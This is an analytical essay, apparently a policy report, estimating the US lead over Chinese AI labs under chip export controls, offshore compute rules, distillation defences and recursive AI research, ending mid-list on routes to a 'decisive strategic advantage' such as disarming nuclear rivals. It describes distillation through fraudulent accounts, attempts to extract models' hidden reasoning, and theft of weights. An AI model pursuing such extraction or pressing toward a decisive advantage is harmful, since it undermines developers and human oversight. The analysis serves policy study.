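Export controls are meant to raise R and reduce c. The United States first restricted advanced AI chips for China in 2022. A year later, it moved to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through overseas affiliates, as The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* recounts. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need for large models. It added 140 more organisations to its trade blacklist, including chip factories and toolmakers.

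The US government has also loosened controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began to review sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The sale must not divert factory capacity from American customers, the buyer must have adequate security procedures, and an independent tester in the United States must verify the chip's performance.

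China cannot yet replace the chips it is losing. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei's individual chips are also much weaker. Its upcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, against 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware. Rubin's advantage in memory is smaller, at twice the capacity and about five times the bandwidth.

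If Chinese labs had only Huawei's output and American labs only Nvidia's, *R* would be 25 in 2026 and 50 in 2027. With Chinese compute tripling each year and *a* = 3, the lag would be about 18 months in 2026 and 21 months in 2027. Even with *a* = 16, it would be 10 to 12 months. The measured lead is shorter than any of these, so Chinese labs must be getting compute or know-how from somewhere else.

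Some of China's AI chips are smuggled. Anthropic cites a case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips. China has legal sources too, including Nvidia chips bought before the export controls and chips made by Huawei's domestic competitors.

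Chinese labs were still only months behind after four years of chip export controls. This is the best evidence against the controls, but nobody can observe how close those labs would have come with unlimited chips. Chinese executives think the shortage matters. Anthropic quotes one from a large cloud company who called the effect of getting controlled American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's own chip industry. He has a motive to exaggerate because he wants better chips, but he has little reason to advertise his company's weakness unless it is real.

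### Rented computing power abroad

A Chinese company that could not import the best chips could still rent time on them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains how this became normal. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) banned exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it didn't say whether renting out their computing power counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of AI chips.

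In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Anthropic cites a later *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models in Southeast Asia.

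On 16 November 2026 the bureau released a rule to close this route, and it took effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give a company based in China more than a set amount of computing power. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is in China and Chinese customers that go through an intermediary. The rule also covers chips already in place, so an operator needs permission to start renting them to a Chinese customer above the limit. It separately requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report each month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates.

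The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit allows roughly 750 of them, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also reports. DeepSeek said that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours on a close variant of the H100. 750 H100s would need about five months to do the same training. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips in one place to train a model comparable to a strong 2024 one, but not nearly enough to train a 2026 flagship.

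The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so splitting the work among several sites that share computing tasks doesn't avoid it. Suppliers also need a licence when the chips will train models that go to Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so a Chinese company can't get around the rule by commissioning a model from someone else. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see. A customer could try to pass off training as exempt work, though operators must file with the bureau to use the exemption.

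The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The bureau had previously advised that a company selling computing power exports nothing and so falls outside its regulations, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The House passed that bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by May. The bureau now says its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, which would have surprised many of the companies involved. An operator with a lot of revenue at stake has good grounds to sue.

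Early evidence of the rule's effect comes mostly from unnamed insiders. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report of 26 November, reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. A source said its next flagship, Kimi K4, was due around the middle of 2027 and that capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall. Moonshot is trying to rent more computing in Europe, but the new rule applies there too.

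If Moonshot released a new model every 12 months instead of every six, the lead over it would grow but not double. Just before each release, its newest model would be 12 months old instead of six, but the average age over the whole cycle would rise from three months to six. Moonshot would therefore be about three months further behind on average, if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. With less compute for training, each new model would probably be further from the frontier at release.

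Z.ai's delay is weaker evidence of the rule's effect. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, and a rule that took effect on the 19th can hardly explain why the model was late. One source attributed part of the delay to defences against distillation and expected the rule to delay the launch further, to early 2027 or later.

Operators already renting to Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The bureau will decide each application separately, so the rule could be a near-total ban in practice or just add a lot of paperwork.

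### Distillation

To distil a rival's model, a developer sends it many prompts and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The rival has already paid for the research and data behind those answers. Anthropic describes Chinese labs creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this, and quotes a former ByteDance researcher who said distillation lets the labs avoid building their own data pipelines.

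In September 2026 Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. If each exchange yielded a thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process, that would be about 200 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, more than 70 times as many. Copied answers on this scale could not replace pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities, but they could help a lot with post-training, which teaches it to do particular tasks well.

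Chan draws the same distinction in comments to VOA. He expects defences against distillation to hurt soonest because they affect the post-training behind intermediate releases, while limits on rented compute will affect the large pretraining runs that flagship models need.

Followers can distill only models they can use, so rivals cannot copy the answers of a company's best model while the company keeps it in-house. Distillation also works best for abilities that show up in a model's answers, so American companies now conceal much of the step-by-step reasoning their models produce before answering. OpenAI says it disrupted an attempt to extract this hidden reasoning and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

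The defences seem to be having some effect. Besides the source who blamed them for Z.ai's delay, The Business Times reports that they have slowed Moonshot, and Tom's Hardware relays a report that DeepSeek is struggling with them too. But Moonshot says that Kimi K3's gains came from changes in the model's architecture. Both sides have an interest in their version, because American companies want legal protection and Chinese ones want credit for their own engineering. Neither has published a test that would settle the question, such as the results of training the same base model with and without the copied data.

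In the formula, distillation reduces the compute a follower needs. If, for illustration, it halved that compute, the lag would shorten by as much as if R were halved, or two to four months for the values in the table. That would be a large part of a seven-month lead.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished model without training it, which immediately erases the developer's lead in that model's abilities. But the thief still needs enough chips to run the model and enough skill to build the next one, so the developer may stay ahead in later models.

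The best-documented precedent is the atomic bomb. In a study of the Manhattan Project, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) describes how dramatically Soviet spying on the American and British programmes succeeded. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the American plutonium design, so the four-year lead would have been longer with better security. AI model weights would be more valuable to steal than the bomb design, because they are the product itself rather than just instructions for making it.

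Security is the obvious defence against theft, and a leader can improve it without anyone's agreement. In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, listed 38 ways of attacking a company's weights and proposed five levels of protection, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. Export law does little to prevent theft, because spies would ignore a licence requirement. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to send advanced weights abroad, and the November 2026 rule abolished that requirement.

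Theft of model weights does not seem to explain why China is so close today. Anthropic would have good reason to complain about such theft, yet it attributes China's position to compute and the use of American models. Theft could still erase a lead faster than anything else, and the victim might not notice.

### Papers and people

Most methods spread without wrongdoing, through papers, open models, conference talks and researchers changing jobs. In Kokotajlo's example, a project makes a tenth of its discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research. When public research speeds up, the leader and the follower both move faster, and the leader's private discoveries are soon worth fewer months of lead.

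Laboratories can respond by publishing less and binding their staff to secrecy, which lengthens the delay s in the formula. But secrecy also slows research, since people who cannot discuss a problem take longer to solve it. Ord examines cases in the wartime nuclear programmes where secrecy worked, failed and backfired.

Limits on the movement of people probably affect China less than they once would have. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work. Many Chinese companies also publish their methods and weights, so American labs learn from them too. If an American company stops publishing while its Chinese competitors carry on, its lead should grow a little, but it is hard to say how much because outsiders can't see how long a method stays secret.

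### Anthropic's case for a 12-to-24-month lead

Anthropic argues in its May 2026 policy paper that tighter controls could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. An American model released that year would then have no Chinese equivalent until 2029 or 2030.

Anthropic considers compute the most important input to a frontier model. China makes too few chips, and Anthropic expects this to continue because China cannot get the most advanced chipmaking machines or produce high-bandwidth memory at scale. Anthropic says that Chinese labs have kept up only because they have talented researchers and get around the shortage through illicit or offshore compute and through distillation. It argues that if governments close both routes, the shortage will start to slow these labs. The effect should then compound, since labs with more compute can run more experiments and find better methods.

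The measures Anthropic recommends would benefit it commercially by raising its Chinese competitors' costs and protecting its products from copying.

The catch-up formula offers a check that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. For a lag of exactly a year, R has to equal ac, and for two years it has to equal (ac)^2. Anthropic cites a study that puts the American advantage in compute at about 11-fold if Washington tightens its restrictions. If Chinese compute triples each year, that ratio gives the following:

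| Yearly fall in the compute required (a) | Lag when R = 11 | R needed for 12 months | R needed for 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 13 months | 9 | 81 |
| 6-fold | 10 months | 18 | 324 |
| 16-fold | 7 months | 48 | 2,304 |

An 11-fold advantage thus reaches the bottom of Anthropic's range only if methods improve at the slowest of these rates. A two-year lead looks out of reach while Chinese compute keeps tripling every year. But the controls could also slow that growth. If Chinese compute grew by only 50% a year, an 11-fold advantage would give a lead of 19 months if *a* is 3 and 13 months if *a* is 6.

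Anthropic would also object to the assumption that methods spread freely. If discovering methods takes a lot of compute and the leader keeps its discoveries secret, the follower falls behind in methods as well. A six-month delay in getting new methods would lengthen every lag in the table by three or four months. A 12-month lead therefore seems achievable if the controls hold, but a 24-month lead would also require Chinese compute to grow slowly and American labs to keep their secrets.

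Concentrating compute could instead shorten the lag. The 11-fold figure compares two national totals, but a government that wants to move quickly can pool its country's chips. Suppose the leading American company puts a fifth of America's AI compute into its best model, and Beijing puts half of China's into one project. The American project then has only 4.4 times as much compute, and the lag is eight months if a and c are both 3.

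### Replies to the case

**Efficiency.** A common objection is that a shortage of compute makes Chinese engineers inventive, and there is some evidence for this. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The company says a new design makes it as good as models with two to three trillion. Anthropic argues that Chinese innovations have so far not made up for the lack of compute, and that better methods multiply the value of compute but cannot replace it.

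A follower's innovations help it gain on the leader only if it keeps them to itself or the leader fails to use them. If Z.ai publishes a design that halves the compute a model needs, American labs can adopt it and R stays the same. Because Chinese labs publish so much, efficiency is a weaker reply than it first appears, though it would become stronger if they stopped doing so.

**Huawei.** The more serious objection is that the controls give Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win. The Straits Times reports that executives at Tencent and Alibaba have told investors that Chinese labs will have to rely more on domestic chips. Zhang Yi of the research firm iiMedia thinks the restrictions could speed up the switch. Z.ai and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei on training systems. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, told VOA that 2027 would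 be "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

Anthropic answers that the export controls did not cause China's main chip programmes, because Beijing launched them years earlier. That is true, but the controls may still have sped them up. Washington has also tried to limit the market for Huawei's chips. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips risks breaking American export rules, according to Mondaq's summary, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

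The two effects would arrive at different times. Suppose the controls double R immediately but also spur China to increase its compute fourfold a year while America's grows threefold. R would return to its old value after about two and a half years, and China would then have a stronger chip industry than it would have had without the controls. Accepting this makes sense only if the next two or three years matter far more than the decade after. Anthropic thinks they do, because it expects AI that transforms the economy and the balance of power by 2028.

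**Retaliation.** China can respond with its own controls, especially on rare-earth metals, whose supply it dominates. In September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies owned by those already on it. The next month China announced sweeping limits on rare-earth exports, and after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, each side suspended its measure for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) put the American suspension into law, and it was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless the bureau extended it. A two-year lead is not secure if it depends on a control that Washington may have to trade away within weeks of announcing it.

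Export controls might also convince Chinese leaders that they are in a race they must win. The Chinese state does not appear to be running a crash programme to build AGI, and its shortage of chips is one reason. Cutting off more chips deepens that shortage, but it also shows Chinese leaders how much Washington thinks is at stake. The mood in the industry has already worsened. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, described the combined measures as a "total lockdown" in the short term, and his online essay on the industry's "darkest hour" circulated widely before it was taken down.

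The Manhattan Project shows how a mistaken belief about a rival can drive a race. The scientists who urged the United States to build the bomb feared that Germany would build it first, but Hitler had decided against a full atomic programme by June 1942, when the American effort was only beginning to grow.

Anthropic argues that companies and governments cut corners when they are level with their rivals, so a large American lead would reduce the pressure to do so. That may well be true for the leader, but a follower that has lost its access to chips has more reason to rush, and Anthropic says little in its paper about how to reassure it.

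### How to tell whether the measures are working

American authorities and companies restricted offshore computing and strengthened defences against distillation within a few months of each other. These were two of the steps Anthropic had asked for, so analysts can start to test its prediction in 2027.

| What to watch | Sign that the measures are working | Sign that they are failing |
|---|---|---|
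| The lead, by release dates and on private tests | It passes nine months and keeps growing | It stays near seven months |
| Moonshot's Kimi K4 | Release in mid-2027 or later | Release around January, on the old schedule |
| Licences for offshore computing after 17 February | Few approvals, with data centres finding other customers | Many approvals, or Chinese customers spread over many small sites |
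| Chinese releases between flagships | Smaller gains, especially on private tests | Gains as large as before |
| Training on Huawei chips | Long runs fail or produce weaker models | A flagship trained entirely on them comes within a few months of the frontier |

Comparing Chinese companies with one another would be especially informative. Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than others on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. If the rule on rented compute is slowing Chinese companies, those two should fall behind DeepSeek, which has been moving to Huawei's chips. If all three slow down by the same amount, distillation defences or a general shortage would be a better explanation.

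Another early clue is that Asian data centres now have spare computing power, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. One would expect this if Chinese customers were leaving, but it would mean less if they had simply moved to operators that vet customers less strictly.

Release delays are weaker evidence, because companies miss their schedules for many reasons and a lab with a disappointing model may prefer to blame the controls. A growing gap in benchmark scores can also mislead, because faster American progress would widen the gap. Only lead times measured with the same tests before and after the controls can show whether they have lengthened the lead.

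## Projecting the lead as AI speeds up research and growth

If AI systems take over much of AI research and progress speeds up, a lead of the same number of months will put the leader further ahead in capability. If progress were five times faster, a seven-month lead would equal 35 months of progress at today's pace. A follower 35 months behind the frontier in November 2026 would have the models of December 2023, when GPT-4 was still the best in the world. The frontier has recently gained 14 points a year on the ECI, so the gap would grow from about 8 points to about 41.

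The gap would take time to open. Suppose the leader starts working at five times today's pace in January, and the follower does the same in August. In those seven months the leader makes 35 months' worth of progress, while the follower only reaches where the leader was in January. After that they move at the same speed, so the gap stays at 35 months' worth of progress and the lead time at seven months.

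This assumes that the follower speeds up only when its own AI is good enough. The result is very different if the follower speeds up earlier or never speeds up.

| When the follower reaches the faster pace | Gap after a year, in months of today's progress | Lead time after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months after the leader | 35 | 7 months |
| At the same time as the leader | 7 | 1.4 months |
| Never | 55 | 55 months |

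The follower would speed up at the same time if the extra progress came from published methods or from AI tools that both sides could buy, but it might never speed up if it lacked the chips to run many automated researchers. An analyst therefore has to check which projects can use the source of the speed-up before multiplying a lead by the faster pace.

### Decisive advantage in a gradual transition

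In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progress sped up gradually. Others had objected to Bostrom's argument that this would require a sudden jump inside one project, because in a gradual transition some rivals would always be only slightly behind. Kokotajlo accepted for the sake of argument that the transition would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the Industrial Revolution could have taken over the world. If so, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough in the faster transition, and technology projects quite often have leads that long.

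He also thought no country managed it the first time because spies and emigrants had decades to carry secrets out of a whole economy. An AI company could hoard its discoveries in one place and would have to keep them secret for only a few years.

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, withdrew the main argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the delay stays at three seconds. Public research speeds up both projects and shortens the delay, so a leader that makes only a small share of the world's discoveries would find it very hard to keep a three-year lead.

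Kokotajlo still thinks that the lead needed for dominance gets shorter as progress gets faster. He also thinks that a single company doing about 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead. A reader suggested that dominance might depend on the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo agreed that this could be a better model. If so, two secretive projects could stay seven months apart while the danger to the follower grew.

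Leaks limit the lead time more than they limit the gap in progress. Suppose a spy always needs six months to steal a new method. At today's pace of research, the method is six months out of date when it arrives. At five times that pace, it is out of date by 30 months of today's progress. Spying would have to get five times faster to be as useful as before, and Kokotajlo doubts that it would speed up nearly as much as research.

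The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that a project that hoards its AI and sells nothing has to buy chips and electricity from an economy that is growing quickly without it, so competitors that trade will soon be able to outspend it. This is a good argument about companies, but it is weaker for states, which can pay for a secret project out of taxes. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily.

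Followers also learn from the leader's products, mostly through distillation. A follower that can copy each new model within a few months of its release will stay only a few months behind in the abilities it can copy. However, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) points out that companies might focus on automating AI research before they use AI widely in the economy. Progress could then accelerate before most of the world knew about it, and followers would have nothing to copy.

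### The research feedback loop

A fivefold pace is only an assumption so far. Whether progress could reach that pace and keep accelerating depends on the research feedback loop, in which better AI does more research, which produces still better AI.

The research organisation Forethought has studied the case in which AI can do all the work of AI researchers but the number of chips stays fixed. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that software progress could then become self-reinforcing, which they call a software intelligence explosion. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) modelled how much faster research would be at the start and how far software could improve before reaching its limits.

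The outcome depends mainly on the returns to research, r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Software efficiency means how much capability a developer's methods get out of a given amount of compute. Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, because the easy discoveries come first. But it also lets the same chips do twice as much research. In the simplest version of the model,

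time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last one.

If r is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the next three take 4.2, 3.0 and 2.1 months. If r is 1, every doubling takes six months. If r is 0.5, the next three take one, two and four years.

If a follower has the same number of chips and goes through the same stages seven months later, and software efficiency doubled every six months before the loop began, the leader's software starts out 2.2 times as efficient as the follower's.

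| Months since the leader's loop began | Leader's software ÷ follower's, r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 18 | 15 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

When r is 2, the gap in software quality between the leader and the follower grows even though the lead time stays at seven months. If the equation held exactly, the leader's software would become infinitely good after about 20 months, so some physical or mathematical limit has to stop the process earlier. If both sides face the same limit, the follower reaches it seven months after the leader and catches up. The leader would have an enormous advantage for several months, but would keep it only if it used that time to stop the follower.

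A difference in chips also changes the lead time. If the follower has half as many chips, each doubling takes it twice as long. When r is 2, the leader's first four doublings take 15 months and the follower's take 31, so the follower's lag grows from seven months to 22. When r is 0.5, the head start gradually stops mattering, and the ratio between the two sides' software tends towards 2, the same as the ratio between their chips. An American advantage in compute would therefore matter far more if r is above 1.

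Nobody has a reliable value for r. Ho and Whitfill say experts disagree because there is no strong evidence, since existing estimates rest on flawed data and models. The two Forethought papers both draw heavily on one set of estimates from 2024, so neither independently confirms the other. A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* accepted that crude estimates can be useful, but thought the paper should have put far more stress on how crude these were.

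### Bottlenecks in chips and experiments

The loop can also stall because research needs compute as well as researchers. By one estimate, OpenAI used 10 percent of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and 90 percent for experiments. If every idea needs a test on scarce chips, a million automated researchers will spend most of their time waiting. How much this slows research depends on how far good thinking can replace experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that two economists tried to measure this from AI companies' spending and got inconclusive results.

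Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way progress could stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost falls only by half. They expect AI to help most where people can cheaply check the results, as when making software run faster, and least with the basic design of models. Progress would then come in spurts, each ending when the part that AI could not improve became the main expense.

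Some new methods also help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is software efficiency and T is training compute. A leader with 10 units of compute cannot exceed a capability of 100, and a follower with 5 units cannot exceed 25, however good their software. Such bottlenecks make a head start in software less valuable and a head start in chips more valuable.

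AI may also speed up progress in only some skills. If it does so in coding and mathematics but not in messier work, the leader could be years ahead in those two but only months ahead in, say, running a factory. An analyst should therefore project the gap separately for each skill that matters to the decision.

### RAND's model of economic feedback

A lead can also grow through the economy, even if AI never automates its own research. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two competing economies. Sytsma says the leader has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback widens its lead faster than the follower can narrow it by any means.

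His model tracks the gaps between the two economies in technology (x), in how widely they use AI (z) and in hardware (h), with a separate gap in capital when investment responds slowly. Once the leader's initial head start is over, the first two gaps change each year as follows:

change in x = λx·x + β·z

change in z = ρ·x + λz·z

Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks on its own. A value of −0.14 halves a gap in about five years as knowledge spreads, while a positive λx means that better AI directly speeds up AI progress. β measures how much developers learn from the use of their systems, and ρ measures how much use increases as technology improves. If hardware is scarce, an economy can use only as much AI as its chips and data centres allow, so h replaces z in the first equation. The hardware gap then grows as the leader reinvests its extra income, at a rate μ.

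Sytsma examines four regimes: hardware can be plentiful or scarce, and investment can respond quickly or slowly. A positive λx makes the lead grow in any of them. If λx is negative, the lead can still grow when

βρ > λx·λz, if hardware is plentiful, or

βμ > λx·(λh + μ), if hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly.

One of Sytsma's examples shows how much hardware matters. All three λ terms are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, βρ is 0.08, above the threshold of 0.0225, so the gap widens. With scarce hardware, βμ is 0.01, below the threshold of 0.015, so the gap shrinks. But if the leader reinvests twice as much, βμ rises to 0.02 and the threshold falls to 0.0075, so the gap widens. A chip shortage can thus hold a leader back at first and later protect its lead, if the leader can afford to build more hardware and the follower cannot.

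Slow investment mostly delays the result. When hardware is plentiful, it has no effect at all on whether the lead grows.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random parameter values, giving the leader a head start of three, six, 12 or 24 months. The economies converged in 20 to 24 percent of runs whatever the head start, but longer head starts made extreme outcomes more common. With fast investment, the leader's income per person reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46 percent of runs with a three-month head start, 53 percent with six months and 62 percent with 24 months.

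These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the inputs Sytsma chose. He drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so AI progress reinforced itself by assumption in about five runs in eight. None of those runs could converge, which means more than half of the others did. He also derived the top of the range from Eth and Davidson's estimates, so his results do not independently support theirs. No data constrain β or ρ. The model also assumes that AI works reliably and can fully replace human labour, and that the feedback stays equally strong for 20 years. Sytsma notes that if followers tried harder as they fell further behind, the runaway gaps would become very large but finite.

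The model is more useful for showing why a lead lasts. Of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 96 percent had a positive λx, and they took about ten years on average. In almost all the rest, the leader reached the gap by reinvesting its income in hardware. Sytsma also tested an intervention in which the follower waited until the leader was five times richer, then restricted the leader's access to chips and slowed the leader's learning. A medium-strength intervention prevented the hundredfold gap in 68 percent of cases where AI progress did not reinforce itself, but in only 6 percent of cases where it did.

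The economic loop matters less than the research loop for a projection to 2028, because factories, power stations and data centres take years to build. But AI companies can already earn revenue from better models and spend it on chips, so some of this feedback occurs well before it shows up in national income.

### The evidence from 2026

Anthropic has published the most direct figures on AI doing AI research. It said in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Despite this increase, Anthropic has found no sustained twofold speedup in its progress.

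These findings are compatible. If 26 percent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Doubling the pace would require half of the work to take no time, and a fivefold pace would require 80 percent. The actual pace could be below 1.35 times, because some of the work Claude leads may be work that nobody would otherwise have done.

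Other figures also show heavy use of AI without showing how much it speeds up research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean more progress. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, an outsider cannot tell whether it rose from 0.01 percent to 1 percent or from 0.1 percent to 10 percent.

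Cunningham and colleagues offer the best available test of whether the loop can sustain itself, which they define as accelerating progress with no growth in staff or chips. Their condition is

r × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1.

The 6.5 comes from the historical relationship between compute and ECI scores, and it implies that gaining one more point requires about 15 percent more software efficiency. The value of r is estimated at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a one-point gain in the model's score raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

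They put the gain at about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4 percent per point. Research also needs more than labour. If labour accounts for a third of the cost, making it four times as productive raises total research effort by only about 1.6 times, or 3 percent per point.

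The value of r is the weakest part of the calculation, because estimates of the yearly gain in software efficiency vary and each implies a different threshold. The last column below shows how much more effective research would have to be than in February 2025, which is e^(16/6.5r).

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied r, if research inputs triple each year | Gain in research effort needed since February 2025 |
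|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 19-fold |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 9-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 3.2-fold |

Cunningham and colleagues are probably right that the loop was not sustaining itself in mid-2026. A tenfold yearly gain in software, the highest estimate they cite, would make it self-sustaining if Anthropic's staff were right about the fourfold figure. But training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, and combined with a tenfold software gain, that should have raised the ECI by 24 or 25 points a year, well above the 14 that Epoch AI has measured. A threefold software gain would have raised it by 16 to 18 points, which is much closer.

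The gain per point may not stay below Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. They think it is increasing, and an average over 16 points doesn't show recent changes. If research effort had doubled over just the last four points, the gain would be 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold.

Forecasts don't rule out either outcome. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute, which combines chips and software, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median for superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, was 8 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with the others, because an AI could build its successor without making progress much faster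 if r is below 1 or experiments are the bottleneck.

### Measurements that should change the projection

The best starting assumption for 2027 is that the lead is about seven months, or longer if the chip controls work, and that AI progresses at one to two times today's pace. A seven-month lead would then equal 7 to 14 months of progress at today's pace. The fivefold case is a scenario to prepare for, and the following measurements would help in judging how likely it is.

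| Measurement | Latest value | What would change the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier's yearly gain on the ECI | About 14 points | 28 points or more, sustained for a year, would double the value of each month of lead |
| Gain in research effort per ECI point | Probably 9 percent or less | 15 percent or more over the latest few models would suggest a self-sustaining loop |
| Time for software efficiency to double with staff and chips held constant | No public figure | Doublings that get shorter would mean a growing gap |
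| Share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers | Almost no public data | A large and rising share, with faster progress, would mean that AI labour is replacing human labour |
| Follower's yearly gain on the ECI | Close to the leader's on average, since the lag has been fairly steady | A simultaneous speed-up would shorten the lead time, while no speed-up would lengthen it |

The first row needs a full year because a few releases can push the pace above the trend for some months, as they did in the spring of 2026.

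Companies would have to supply most of the other figures. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their software efficiency is improving, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. A company could also give randomly chosen teams a better model and compare their results with other teams'. To find out whether experiments are the bottleneck, it could vary teams' staff and compute separately. It would be easier to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, a shortage of compute will limit automated researchers too.

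Sytsma would also measure how quickly businesses are adopting AI, how much of the income is reinvested in hardware, and how much developers learn from use. These factors bear on whether a lead will last through the 2030s.

If the leader keeps its best systems private, observers who rely on public benchmark scores will learn of its progress late. If AI progress is five times as fast as today, holding a model back for two months hides as much progress as now takes ten months.

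## Judging what a lead is worth

The value of a lead depends on what its holder can do before its rivals catch up that they cannot undo later. The largest proposed benefit is a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for technological and other superiority "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Having the best AI products doesn't meet that standard, and neither does being able to win a conventional war against any single rival. To gain such an advantage, the United States would have to prevail over Russia's nuclear weapons as well as China's.

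People have suggested three main ways to get there:

- disarming every nuclear rival, or making its weapons useless
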